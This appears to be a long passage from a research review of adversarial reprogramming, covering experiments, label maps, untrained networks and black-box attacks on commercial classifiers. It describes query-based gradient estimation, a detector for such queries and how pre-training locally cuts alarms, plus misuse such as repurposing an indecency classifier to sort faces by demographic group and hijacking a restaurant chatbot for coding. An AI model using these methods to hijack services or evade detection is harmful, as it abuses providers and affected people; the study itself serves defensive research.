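Some of the rewritten surnames suggest that the program uses words the question network already associates with certain types of question. The program turns "Murphy" into "world live exp city What university All is off". The network classifies this as a question about a place, and the label map converts "place" to "Scottish". "Ferreiro" and "Henriques" become strings containing "Who", so the network classifies them as "person", which the label map converts to "Portuguese".

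The program may have learned which groups of letters are typical of Portuguese names and output "Who" when it finds them. The source network would then be doing its original job of recognizing that "who" signals a question about a person. In the extreme case, the program would identify the language completely, and any accurate question classifier would pass the answer along, as the XOR network did once the program had multiplied x2 by zero. A score of 99% would then show only that the network can still classify questions.

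The one-layer network is evidence against the extreme version, but it is a weak substitute for the program. It has the same window as the program but not necessarily the same number of adjustable values, and it averages its results over the whole text. When paired with an untrained convolutional network, the program reached 93.1% on surnames, more than 21 points above the one-layer network. So even without help from earlier training, the program can achieve far more than the one-layer test suggests.

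The film-review networks, which had the largest programs, gave similar results. Two of the three did almost as well on Arabic tweets untrained as trained, with a difference of 11 tweets out of 400 in each case. The third, an ordinary LSTM, performed at chance when untrained. Training on reviews may have given it something essential, or its random weights may simply have made a good program hard to find, a possibility Elsayed and colleagues had raised for image networks.

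Neekhara and colleagues also varied the window size. When the window covered a single token, which reduces the program to a substitution cipher, accuracy dropped markedly on both tasks they tried. With larger windows, the program was therefore probably doing some of the combining of neighbouring letters or words. In the image-patch experiments, by contrast, the program was limited to single letters, and the splice-junction scores were still high.

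| Case | Learned before the source network | Learned after it | Untrained network in main results | Small model without the source network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice2Series | Constants around the data | Nothing | No | No |
| Image patches | One patch per token | Nothing, except in the three-label test | Yes | Linear layer on averaged patches |
| Antibody loops | One mixture of words per amino acid | Linear readout | No | No |
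| Protein classification | One sparse mixture of words per amino acid | Nothing, or cut-offs for quantities | No | No |
| Word substitution | One replacement per five-token window | Nothing | Yes | One-layer network |

A small model trained on the task can show how well the wrapper might perform alone, provided that it has about as many trainable parameters as the wrapper and can combine tokens in the same ways. Neither of the two small models meets both conditions. The LSTMs that Vinod and colleagues trained from scratch help show whether reprogramming is worthwhile, but not which part of the reprogrammed system is responsible for its performance.

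## Trials on networks reachable only through an interface

Researchers trained nearly all the programs described so far by gradient descent on a network whose weights they had. Someone who wants to reprogram another company's classifier usually has only black-box access. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, showed that the scores a classifier returns are enough to learn a program. They intended the method for hospitals and researchers with little data and small budgets, but an attacker could also use it.

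### Estimating the gradient from the answers

The program is the 2018 frame, with W again the grid of adjustable numbers. To find out which changes to W lower the loss, Tsai and colleagues nudge the whole grid in q random directions and measure how the loss changes each time:

```
slope_j            = [ loss(W + β·U_j) − loss(W) ] / β
estimated gradient = d × average over j of ( slope_j · U_j )
```

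Each nudge direction U_j has length one, β is 0.01, and d is the number of entries in W. If the loss falls from 0.700 to 0.699 after a nudge, the slope is −0.1, and the update moves W further in that direction. A single nudge gives the slope in only one direction, but with enough random nudges the estimate comes close to the true gradient.

The source network has to classify each training picture once with the current frame and once with each nudged frame, so

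```
queries = updates × pictures per update × (q + 1)
```

For a trial on a Microsoft service, Tsai and colleagues used 930 training pictures and q = 10, which meant 11 queries per picture. One pass through the pictures, at 20 per update, takes about 47 updates and 930 × 11 = 10,230 queries, the number they report. At $2 per thousand queries, the trial cost $20.46.

A frame around a picture 200 pixels wide, in an image 299 pixels wide, has about 148,000 adjustable numbers. A gradient estimated from only ten random directions is almost at right angles to the true gradient, though on average it still points slightly downhill. The whole run tries about 470 directions, so the final W is the random starting grid plus a weighted sum of about 470 random patterns, whereas ordinary gradient descent can adjust all 148,000 numbers separately.

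Li and Lee (2023), in *Efficient Black-Box Speaker Verification Model Adaptation with Reprogramming and Backend Learning*, adapted networks that check whether two recordings come from the same speaker. They computed the loss from the black box's output but took the gradient from a small network running alongside it. On one network, trained mostly on English and adapted to Chinese, the method cut the error rate from 11.5% to 7.9%. Most of the gain came from a learned output stage, which lowered the rate to 8.3% without a program.

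### Three medical tasks

Tsai and colleagues first tested their method on three tasks using ImageNet classifiers, which they treated as black boxes. One task was to tell 503 people with autism from 531 without it, using a grid of correlations between activity in different brain regions. Another was to grade diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, from 0 to 4 in photographs of the retina. The third, which the paper calls melanoma detection, was to sort pictures of skin lesions into seven types. They assigned several ImageNet labels to each possible answer and averaged the probabilities of those labels.

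| Task | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned | Frame learned with gradients | Frame learned from queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism (two networks) | 50.2–51.6% | 52.1–52.9% | 72.3–73.0% | 70.1–70.3% |
| Retinopathy (three networks) | 67.2–73.4% | 71.3–76.6% | 75.2–80.5% | 72.3–79.3% |
| Skin lesions (three networks) | 70.2–72.1% | 68.6–76.9% | 80.8–82.1% | 78.3–81.7% |

Reprogramming without gradients lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points. In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) repeated the retina and skin tasks and found a similar gap, which grew to nearly six points when training images were scarce.

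The frames learned from queries also beat fine-tuning in all eight comparisons, by 0.1 to 18 points. The largest margins are the least convincing because they come from the autism task, where the fine-tuned networks barely did better than guessing. Two methods designed for that data set score 65.4% and 69.4%, so the fine-tuned networks evidently didn't use a signal that other methods can find. Reprogramming beats the better of those two methods by 0.9 points, which could easily be chance with about a thousand people.

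About 70% of the pictures in the original skin dataset show the same type of lesion. Tsai and colleagues balanced the training set, but if the test set kept the original proportions, a classifier that always predicted the most common type would do about as well as several of the fine-tuned and newly trained networks.

### Two commercial services

Tsai and colleagues then paid for access to real services. Clarifai, which sells image recognition, had one classifier that separates indecent pictures from the rest and another with five labels, including "gore", "drugs" and "safe". Microsoft Custom Vision trains a classifier on pictures the customer uploads but keeps the network hidden. The researchers used it to train a classifier on 43 kinds of traffic sign, so in this case they knew the original training data.

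| Original task | New task | Queries | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai, indecent or not | Autism | 24,000 | $23.20 | 65.7% |
| Clarifai, five labels | Autism | 23,800 | $23.04 | 67.3% |
| Clarifai, five labels | Retinopathy | 26,400 | $31.68 | 72.8% |
| Microsoft, traffic signs | Autism | 10,230 | $20.46 | 67.8% |

The paper puts the total expense of reprogramming the two services for the autism task at under $24. By its own figures, that is true of each service separately, and the two together cost $43.50. (It also gives two accuracies for the Microsoft run, 67.8% in the table and 69.15% in the text.)

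Each autism score comes from about 104 test subjects, so it has a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points. That is precise enough to rule out guessing, which would score about 51%, but not to rank the services. The Microsoft run scored 48% when it used only one perturbation per update. The retinopathy score is slightly below the 73.4% of a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, though that network had twice as many training images.

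The indecency classifier is the most interesting case for the question of narrow training. Its two scores add up to one, so it effectively returns a single number per image. Since the frame is constant, the network itself must have turned a grid of brain correlations into a number that carries some information about the diagnosis. However, a fairly simple function might reach 66%, and Tsai and colleagues didn't compare the result with that of a linear classifier or an untrained network.

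### Querying once, then working locally

A frame learned for a remote network is useful only with that network, so every new picture requires another query. In *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (April 2026), Zhang, Cai and colleagues avoid this by sending each training picture to the service once and recording the probabilities it returns. They then freeze a freely available network and train one linear layer on top to reproduce those probabilities. Finally, they learn a frame for this local network by ordinary gradient descent, using the correct answers for the new task, and can then classify new pictures without the service.

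They tested this on satellite images showing ten types of land, with 16 training pictures per type and so 160 queries. They compared it with Tsai and colleagues' method and with BlackVIP, a 2023 method that also relies on repeated queries but varies the program with the picture. On Clarifai, Tsai and colleagues' method reached 68.1% accuracy for $48.10 and BlackVIP 72.1% for $67.30, including the cost of classifying the test pictures. The local network reached 83.2% for $0.20.

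The difference was greater with GPT-4o, a general model from 2024. It classified 59.4% of the images correctly when asked directly, and 59.1% and 60.1% with the two query methods. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small change to the model's robustness. In one example, GPT-4o's written answer mentioned the pattern added to a photograph of a flower and still described the flower correctly. Zhang and colleagues' own method scored 87.2%, but that is the accuracy of the local network, not of a reprogrammed GPT-4o.

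How much the remote network contributed is a separate question. On the same satellite images, a local network with a frame and a learned linear layer got 80.1% without any service, only three points less than with Clarifai's help. Zhang and colleagues also averaged results over ten image data sets, with two kinds of network standing in for the service:

| Method | ImageNet classifier as service | CLIP as service |
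|---|---|---|
| Local network reprogrammed, no service | 45.3% | 38.2% |
| BlackVIP, repeated queries | 34.8% | 62.9% |
| Service queried once, then local network | 50.4% | 65.4% |
| Service reprogrammed with full access | 56.8% | 74.4% |

(The two columns use different local networks and different amounts of training data, so they aren't comparable with each other.)

Someone with black-box access to the ImageNet classifier would get better results by reprogramming a free network than by using BlackVIP on the classifier. A single round of queries improves on the free network alone by about five points. The bottom row shows that the remote network was nevertheless the more capable of the two, and that it scored low under repeated queries because the search for a program was poor.

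CLIP contributes much more, but it is a general-purpose classifier. It learned to match pictures with descriptions, so it can sort pictures by any list of names, and it averages 57.2% on these data sets without reprogramming. Its answers to the single round of queries are already attempts at the new task, and the local network learns from them.

A local substitute also has limits. On a data set of 101 kinds of food, the local network scored 68.8%, below the 85.9% that CLIP scored alone. When the service was a model trained specifically on skin diseases, the local network scored 63.6% on skin lesions, barely above the service's own 62.5%.

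### Spotting the attack in the queries

Someone learning a frame through queries sends the provider the same picture again and again with slightly different borders. Zheng and colleagues tested a detector that looks for this pattern. For each account, it stores a compressed version of every query and measures the average distance from each new query to the 50 most similar earlier ones. If that average falls below a threshold, the provider blocks the account. The researchers set the threshold so that a random stream of ImageNet pictures would trigger false alarms 0.1% of the time.

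The detector needs 50 stored queries before it can evaluate the next one, so it can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries. It raised between 83% and 97% of the possible alarms. In one run on the retina task, 134,400 queries set off 2,266 alarms, so the attacker would have needed a new account about every 59 queries.

An attacker can reduce the number of queries by first learning the frame on a local network and then adjusting it on the target. With this method, the detector raised 68% to 89% of the possible alarms. Over 4,680 to 26,400 queries, this meant 73 to 461 blocked accounts, which is still a nuisance but far fewer than before.

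These runs also bear on whether the attacker needs the remote network. Before sending any queries, the attacker had a local network that did the new task with 79.4% to 80.9% accuracy. After the adjustment, the target network scored between 75.9% and 82.2%. The attacker had to open hundreds of accounts and gained at most 1.9 points.

The detection rates are probably optimistic. Zheng and colleagues assumed unlimited memory for old queries and did not test an attacker who knows about the detector and disguises the similarity between queries. Real customers may also send pictures that resemble one another more than random ImageNet photographs do, which would cause more false alarms. The trial may have covered only part of an attack, because the query totals equal one pass over the 2,400 or 780 test pictures, while the stated ten passes over the larger training sets would take many more queries.

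### Misuse outside research

Elsayed and colleagues warned in 2018 that adversarial reprogramming could be used to steal computing or to perform tasks that break a provider's ethical rules. Their own method made little sense for theft because it required the network's weights, and anyone who has those can run the network without stealing computing from its owner. The black-box method works without the weights, but Tsai and colleagues paid the normal price for every query. A thief would need a free service or a way to avoid the bill, and would still have to get better results than a free local network could give.

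The concern about forbidden tasks is harder to dismiss, because the attacker may care more about hiding behind the provider than about saving money. Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, took a publicly available classifier for indecent images and, using only its inputs and outputs, made it sort faces into demographic groups. Accuracy on these two-way choices ranged from 64% to 86%. The researchers ran the test on their own computer, and each search took about ten million queries, which a provider would probably notice.

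None of the studies or press reports discussed here documents a real attack that reprogrammed a deployed classifier. This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a provider that doesn't compare successive queries might see only odd-looking pictures.

The closest documented cases involve chatbots. In March 2026, users discovered that Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-service bot, could solve programming exercises and write Python, according to a project description carried by FeedBagel. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that a developer then turned Pepper into a coding assistant and published instructions for doing the same with other bots. The project's page, quoted in *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026), lists Home Depot and IKEA among the next candidates. Chipotle first called the reports "misinformation" and later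 blocked this use, according to *This AI Coding Tool Runs on Burritos*.

This is the theft of computing that Elsayed and colleagues had in mind, but it reveals little about narrow training. A bot that writes Python on request almost certainly runs on a language model trained on text containing code. The restaurant restricted the model's job, probably with written instructions, and users got around this by asking for something else in plain language. They didn't need a learned program or a label map because the model could already write code. The indecency classifier, by contrast, was not trained on brain data, and its scores have no diagnostic meaning without a fitted wrapper.

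## Experiments that vary the network: broad, narrow and no training

To find out what a network's original training contributes, researchers have to change only that training and keep the network's design and the new task the same. They have compared broad training on a dataset such as ImageNet, narrow training on a single small task such as recognizing the ten digits, and no training at all.

### The untrained networks of 2018

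Elsayed and colleagues tried to reprogram random-weight versions of their six image classifiers to read MNIST digits. Five reached 10.3% to 45.4% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing. The sixth, a 50-layer ResNet, reached 93.3%, 1.7 points below its trained version. They concluded that the original task matters for reprogramming.

The comparison was not quite even, because frames for the trained networks were trained for 400 passes over the training digits and frames for the untrained ones for only 80 to 333. But shorter training can't be the whole explanation, since with 200 passes the untrained ResNet-50 succeeded and an Inception network failed.

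The three untrained ResNets scored 93.3% with 50 layers, 17.6% with 101 and 10.3% with 152. A small problem at every layer could produce this order, although the two deeper networks also had the fewest passes. Elsayed and colleagues suggested a cause of this kind, that random weights may be badly scaled and so make a network perform poorly for reasons unrelated to what it has learned.

### One network with three histories

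*Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2021) comes from the group that later built the query detector. The group first tried to reprogram CWNet, a small convolutional network they had trained on handwritten Chinese numerals, to classify MNIST digits. This looked easier than reprogramming a network trained to recognize things like sharks and ostriches, but it failed whatever settings they tried. They then tested 14 combinations of network, original training and new task.

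Seven of the 14 use AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Six of these give the most direct comparison in this literature, because the design stays the same while the history changes:

| AlexNet's original training | MNIST digits | Chinese numerals |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 90.1% | 97.2% |
| Chinese numerals | 21.8% | – |
| MNIST digits | – | 49.1% |
| None | 20.5% | 28.7% |

The program was a frame in the 2018 style, fitted to 5,000 training images and tested on 1,000. The researchers used only the first ten ImageNet labels, so every network had ten usable outputs and the ImageNet version got no advantage from having more labels.

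Training on Chinese numerals raised the MNIST score by only 13 images in 1,000, which could easily be chance. Training on MNIST raised the Chinese numeral score by about 20 points, but left it 48 points below the score with ImageNet training. CWNet's scores were similar, at 19.1% on MNIST and 45.3% on Chinese numerals. So similarity between the old task and the new one was not enough for reprogramming to work well.

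The size of the program doesn't explain the gap either. The ImageNet version still classified 76.5% of the MNIST digits correctly with a frame only 64 pixels wide, which has about a fifteenth as many adjustable numbers.

### Does narrow data leave a simple function?

Zheng and colleagues suggest that reprogramming works when the source network has learned a complex function and the new task is simple. A large network doesn't necessarily learn a complex function. They cite findings that when a large network learns from a small, simple data set, its layers come to represent the data in very similar ways, and some layers stop affecting the answer. Such a network would compute something simple despite its size, so a frame would have little complex computation to reuse.

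This fits the AlexNet results, and also the 46.0% that the ImageNet version scored on CIFAR-10, a harder new task. It is still an interpretation made after the fact, because Zheng and colleagues didn't measure how complex each network's function was. (Their formal theory concerns something else, namely how far the gradients for different images agree.)

The networks also differed in how much training they had, as well as in its breadth. ImageNet supplied about 1.2 million photographs, MNIST 60,000 images and the Chinese set 7,000. At ten passes with ten images per update, the network trained on MNIST had about 60,000 weight updates, while the one trained on Chinese numerals, the narrow network that reprogrammed worst, had only about 7,000.

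Another difference is that the digits were much smaller than the network's input, so the researchers padded them with zeros. The narrow networks had apparently been trained with only zeros in the area the frame later filled. A network trained on enlarged digits might respond better to a frame. A fairer test of breadth would be to train one network on photographs from ten categories and another on the same number of photographs from a thousand.

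Narrowly trained networks don't always fail at the new task. The question classifiers that Neekhara and colleagues reprogrammed in 2018 were trained on only 4,361 questions in six categories, which is at least as narrow as training on ten numerals, and they still sorted surnames almost perfectly. But the five-token programs may have done much of the sorting, which a constant frame can't do, so the AlexNet runs are better evidence of what narrow training leaves in a network.

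### A setting that switched off part of the network

In *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, Matthias Englert and Ranko Lazić pointed out another possible explanation for the low scores of untrained networks, one unrelated to learning.

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep the values inside the network at a steady scale. For each value it receives, such a layer computes

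```
normalised value = (value − mean) / √variance
```

During training, a normalisation layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images and keeps a running record of both. After training, it applies the recorded values to every input. In the software that Englert and Lazić used, the recorded mean starts at 0 and the recorded variance at 1, so the layer returns each value unchanged. An untrained network therefore runs as if it had no normalisation layers, even though its designers relied on them.

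Without normalisation, small errors of scale can multiply from layer to layer. Suppose each of 50 layers halves the differences between one picture and another. By the last layer, the differences have shrunk by a factor of 2⁵⁰, about a quadrillion, and the network's output is practically the same for every picture. The gradient shrinks too, because it passes back through the same layers, so it provides almost no guidance in the search for a program. If each layer doubled the differences instead, the differences and the gradient would both grow enormously.

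To correct this, Englert and Lazić fed each random network a single batch of 50 images of pure noise and let the normalisation layers record the mean and variance. This changed no weights, and noise contains no information about digits or photographs. They then froze everything and trained programs on MNIST.

They combined picture and program in two ways. One was the 2018 frame. The other was a blend, which stretches the digit to the full size of the input and mixes it with a full-sized program. The best all-round mixture had about 5% digit and 95% program. Four of their six designs also appear in the 2018 study:

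| Network | Trained, frame (2018) | Untrained, frame (2018) | Untrained, corrected, frame | Untrained, corrected, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5% | 45.4% | 77.3% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 95.0% | 93.3% | 77.1% | 88.8% |
| ResNet-101 V2 | 96.6% | 17.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| ResNet-152 V2 | 95.3% | 10.3% | 33.6% | 72.0% |

The last two columns show averages over five sets of random weights. The frames in the fourth column have roughly the same proportions as those used in 2018. With the blend, the other two designs, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, scored 91.1% and 91.8%.

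The gap between trained and untrained networks fell from 52 points to about 7 for Inception V3, and from 79 to about 6 for ResNet-101. This suggests that 50 images of noise and a better way of adding the program could provide most of the apparent benefit of training on photographs.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the normalisation, because the main experiments include no run with the default settings, and the size of the training steps and the number of passes also differ from 2018. At least ResNet-50 V2 didn't need the correction, since it did better without it in 2018 than in either of the later columns.

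Scores of about 91% don't require much either, since the linear classifiers listed earlier get between 88.0% and 91.8% of MNIST digits right. The program is the same for every digit, so it can't act as a linear classifier by itself, but the random network may have had to supply little more than a good linear rule. The exception is EfficientNet-B0, which reached 95.1% when the digit made up nearly half of the blend. That matches the weakest of the trained networks of 2018.

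Englert and Lazić also tried two harder datasets built like MNIST. With the 5% mixture, the six untrained networks scored 69.8% to 77.2% on pictures of clothing and 42.9% to 75.6% on handwritten Japanese characters. Englert and Lazić didn't test trained networks on either dataset, so it is unclear how much training would have improved the scores.

The default settings may also have spoiled other comparisons. The untrained ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B4 that classified only about half of the splice junctions correctly also contain normalisation layers, and Neekhara and colleagues describe those networks only as randomly initialised.

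### An untrained EfficientNet at 11.8% and at 91.8%

Zheng and colleagues also tested an untrained EfficientNet on MNIST, and it scored 11.8%. That is 80 points below Englert and Lazić's average for the same family of networks. The two experiments differ in many ways:

| | Zheng and colleagues | Englert and Lazić |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | No correction described | Recorded from 50 noise images |
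| Training digits | 5,000 | 60,000 |
| Updates to the program | 10,000 | 24,000 |
| Optimiser | Steps of fixed size | Adam, which adapts the step for each number |
| Program at the start | Blank | Random |
| Combination with the digit | Frame | Blend |
| Labels the network could choose | 10 | 1,000 |

How the digit and program are combined explains little of the gap, since Englert and Lazić's EfficientNet also reached almost 89% with a frame of similar proportions. The number of labels should, if anything, have made their version harder. The remaining possible explanations are the normalisation, the data, the optimiser and the starting point, and neither paper varies these one at a time.

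One detail in Zheng and colleagues' results supports the normalisation explanation. Their untrained EfficientNet scored 11.8% both before and after they trained the frame, and 9.0% both times on Chinese numerals. One would expect this if the network hardly responds to its input, but a poor starting point or a badly chosen step size could have the same effect.

The correction doesn't explain the AlexNet results, because the standard AlexNet has no batch normalisation layers. Its random weights might still be badly scaled, which would make the 20.5% another technical failure. Bad scaling is a less convincing explanation for the narrowly trained AlexNet, because its weights were scaled well enough for it to learn its original task.

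### Frozen language models

A second set of comparisons comes from studies of transformers, the design behind today's language models. Their attention layers move information between tokens, and their feedforward layers process each token separately.

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, took GPT-2, a language model trained on English text, and froze all of its attention and feedforward layers. They then trained four other parts for each new task:

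- an input layer that converts each piece of data into a token
- the numbers that mark each token's position
- a linear output layer that reads the last token
- the scale and shift values in the layer-normalisation steps, which adjust each token as it moves through the network

Together, the trained parts make up less than 0.1% of the network. The first three belong to a wrapper, although the output layer reads the network's internal values rather than its output scores. The scale and shift values are inside the source network, so training them is, strictly speaking, a light form of fine-tuning. As with the image patches, no trained part can combine one token with another, and only the frozen attention layers do that.

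The researchers repeated the experiment with four other networks. One had been trained on photographs. Another had been trained only on a task called bit memory, in which the network sees five long strings of random bits and must then restore one of them after half its bits are hidden. The third had random weights. The fourth also had random weights, but their average and spread in each layer matched those of the trained GPT-2.

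| Original training | Bit memory | Nested lists | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Protein folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 100% | 38.4% | 98.0% | 68.2% | 12.7% |
| Photographs | 100% | 37.4% | 97.8% | 72.5% | 7.5% |
| Bit memory | 100% | 35.4% | 97.8% | 62.6% | 7.8% |
| None, rescaled weights | 100% | 37.4% | 97.2% | 56.5% | 11.0% |
| None | 75.8% | 34.3% | 91.7% | 61.7% | 9.3% |

(The nested-list task is to work out expressions such as "the largest of 4, 3 and the smaller of 2 and 3". The protein task has 1,195 possible answers.)

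Training on bit memory, which is about as narrow as training can be and uses random data, raised accuracy on MNIST from 91.7% to 97.8%, almost as high as training on English did. The opposite happened with AlexNet, where training on one set of digits was nearly useless preparation for another.

The rescaled weights reached 97.2%, although they contain nothing learned except a suitable scale for each layer. A possible explanation is therefore that bit-memory training did little more on MNIST than put the weights on a better scale, much as the noise images did for the batch-normalisation layers.

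The differences between training histories are larger on CIFAR-10. Training on English raised the untrained network's score by 6.5 points and training on the bit memory task raised it by 0.9, while rescaling the untrained network's weights lowered it by 5.2. Lu and colleagues conclude that better starting values alone can't reproduce the benefit of language training. But broad training did not help on every task, and on protein folds the network trained on photographs did worse than the untrained one.

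Another CIFAR-10 experiment kept the scale and shift values frozen, which is closer to true reprogramming. Accuracy fell to 61.5% for the language model and 55.0% for the randomly initialized one, leaving a gap of 6.5 points.

On some of these tasks, the network's design mattered more than its training. A randomly initialized LSTM with the same number of layers as the transformer, and extra connections to make it more like one, reached 43.5% on CIFAR-10 and 16.7% on nested lists. A randomly initialized transformer scored about 18 points higher on each task. Training the transformer on English added another 6.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on nested lists.

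### What random transformers can do

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, separated the wrapper from the network more strictly. In small random transformers, they trained only the input vectors that represent tokens and positions and the linear layer that produces the answer, and froze everything in between. The table gives the median of ten runs. Width is the number of values that represent each token.

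| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Random, width 1,024, only the output layer trained | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding the value paired with a marker | 100% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 27.3% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 100% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 100% |

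The input vectors determine how the numbers are represented, but they can't do the addition, since the vector for 57 is the same whatever number comes next. In modular addition, the trained vectors arranged the 199 numbers in circles, as fully trained networks also do. Training the wrapper had produced a representation in which the operations of the random layers amount to addition.

The results depend heavily on this code. With random input vectors, the output layer alone fails at three of the four tasks, as the second column shows. Width matters just as much. According to Zhong and Andreas, the successes occur because a wide random network already performs many small computations, each involving only a few of the directions in its internal space, and the wrapper steers the data into the right ones.

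Random networks do badly when a task needs more of that space. A random transformer memorised 4.5% of a set of arbitrary associations, while a fully trained one of the same size memorised 80.5%. On simple children's stories, a random transformer 512 values wide predicted the next word about as well as a fully trained one only 32 values wide. The random transformer's own stories were largely grammatical but made little sense. Random transformers could also imitate other small transformers, but the error rose sharply as the width of the imitated model increased from 12 to 16 to 32.

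These failures look more like real limits than the failures in image networks, because they get steadily worse as the tasks get harder. In theory, though, more is possible. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a fully random transformer reproduce a kernel estimator, a standard statistical method that predicts by averaging known examples, with the most weight on the closest ones.

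### Missing ability or failed search

With corrected normalisation, untrained image networks could be reprogrammed to reach about 90% on MNIST, so a lack of training did not prevent that accuracy. This doesn't prove that better programs existed for the 2018 networks that failed, because recording a new mean and variance changes the function a network computes.

Repeated trials suggest that reprogramming often fails because of the search for a program, not the network. When the digit filled nearly half the width of the frame, Englert and Lazić's EfficientNet averaged 51.5% accuracy over five trials, with a standard deviation of 45 points. They report that spreads this large occur because some trials produce a working program and others don't. But each trial also used new random weights, so some failures may be due to the weights. Running several searches on the same weights would help separate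 the two causes.

The narrow networks are the harder case. Zheng and colleagues always started from a blank frame and used a fixed label map. They argue that a better label map could rescue at most three of the ten digits, because before reprogramming the network assigns nearly all of them to a few labels. Their argument covers only maps that use the highest-scoring label. Li and colleagues used the full set of output scores and recovered much of the structure of new tasks before training any program, but their networks were broadly trained. The same test on the AlexNet trained on Chinese numerals would show whether its outputs still contain the information needed to tell MNIST digits apart.

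If they don't, training on simple data may have left no program that works, as Englert and Lazić prove can happen when much smaller networks are trained for a long time. But their proof concerns training that continues without end, and this AlexNet was trained for only ten passes through 7,000 images.

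## Experiments that vary the wrapper

Researchers have kept the source network fixed and changed the program or the label map to find out whether a poor score comes from the network or the wrapper. In forecasting studies, they have also removed the network.

### One picture through five label maps

Suppose a source network has only four labels, and the new task is to tell satellite pictures of rivers from pictures of forests. For one picture of a river, the network returns these probabilities:

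```
shark 0.10    ostrich 0.15    broccoli 0.40    maze 0.35
```

Random pairing, the kind of map used in 2018, does not depend on the data. If "shark" happens to stand for river and "ostrich" for forest, the answer is forest, because "ostrich" scores 0.15 and "shark" scores 0.10. The other two labels do not affect the answer.

The next three maps depend on how the network labels the training pictures. Suppose it gives ten pictures of each kind these top labels:

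| | Shark | Ostrich | Broccoli | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Forest | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

Frequency pairing matches each answer with a label that the network often gives to that answer's pictures, without using any label twice. It starts from the largest count, so forest gets "broccoli" and river gets "maze". The answer for the river picture is still forest, by 0.40 to 0.35.

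A third kind of map repeats the count during training, because the top labels change as the program changes. If a new version of the program makes the network label most images of rivers "shark", the map reassigns river to "shark". Each answer still has only one label, but the program no longer has to steer the network towards a label chosen in advance.

A probabilistic map uses all the counts. Four of the 12 pictures labelled "broccoli" were rivers, so a third of the broccoli probability goes to river and the rest to forest:

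```
river  = 0.10·1 + 0.15·0 + 0.40·(4/12) + 0.35·(5/6) = 0.525
forest = 0.10·0 + 0.15·1 + 0.40·(8/12) + 0.35·(1/6) = 0.475
```

Now the answer is river. A refined version counts the probabilities of several top labels for each training picture instead of only the first.

A linear readout can give each score any weight, including a negative one. It might learn to answer "river" whenever the maze score minus half the broccoli score is above zero. Here that gives 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15, so the answer is "river". This rule helps if forests raise the broccoli score far more than the maze score, a difference that counting top labels would not show. The other maps are also weighted sums, but their weights are more restricted.

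With 1,000 source labels and ten answers, a linear readout has 10,010 trainable parameters, more than the 7,850 in a linear classifier that classifies MNIST digits from their pixels. The readout can therefore learn a good deal about the new task, but any nonlinear processing still has to happen in the source network.

### Changing all three parts

*On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (Ye, Chen and Liu, 2026) reports a small experiment that varied the program, the label map and the source network. The source networks were trained to classify upright MNIST digits and returned only the most likely digit. The new task was to classify digits turned on their side as odd or even.

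The program either did nothing or turned every picture by the same multiple of 90 degrees. The label map either split the ten digits at a single cut-off or assigned each digit freely to "odd" or "even". That makes at most 4,096 different wrappers, few enough to find the best one on the training pictures with certainty, so a failed search can't explain a poor result. With 3,200 training pictures, the error rates on new pictures were as follows:

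| Program | Label map | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cut-off | 43.9% | 39.6% |
| None | Free | 39.8% | 35.4% |
| Rotation | Cut-off | 36.1% | 33.5% |
| Rotation | Free | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Rotation | Free, untrained network | 43.6% | 50.8% |

The full wrapper found the right rotation from 50 training pictures, whereas the restricted wrappers still failed with 3,200. The wrapper without the rotation fails because the network misclassifies too many digits, and the one with the cut-off fails because its map can't express a rule that alternates between odd and even.

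The experiment is good evidence that the three parts depend on one another. It is poor evidence that the network has a hidden ability, because the rotation turns the digits upright again and the network then does the job it was trained for.

### A readout with no trained program

In September 2026, Li and colleagues tested how much a label map could do alone. They sent each training picture through a frozen network once, recorded statistics of all 1,000 output scores and calculated a linear readout directly, without gradient descent. For each possible answer c, the readout computes

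```
score(c) = z·Σ⁻¹μ_c − ½ μ_c·Σ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c
```

Here z is the list of output scores for a new picture, μ_c is the average list for training pictures with answer c, and π_c is the share of training pictures with that answer. The matrix Σ describes how the scores vary together among pictures with the same answer. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the influence of combinations of scores that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the answer. With a single score, a variance of one and equally common answers, the formula becomes μ_c·z − μ_c²/2, which is the rule used to count squares from the sum s.

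Σ has about half a million distinct entries, and many are hard to estimate, so the researchers blended it with a simpler matrix in which the scores are uncorrelated. They used held-out pictures to choose the strength of the blend.

The experiments used 12 image tasks, such as recognising flowers, cars, textures and traffic signs. The table gives results for ResNet-18, a small ImageNet classifier. SVHN consists of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers.

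| Label map | Program | Average of 12 tasks | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairing | Trained | 27.2% | 63.0% | 73.5% |
| Frequency pairing | Trained | 37.2% | 65.7% | 73.1% |
| Pairing updated during training | Trained | 40.6% | 65.5% | 75.2% |
| Probabilistic | Trained | 45.3% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
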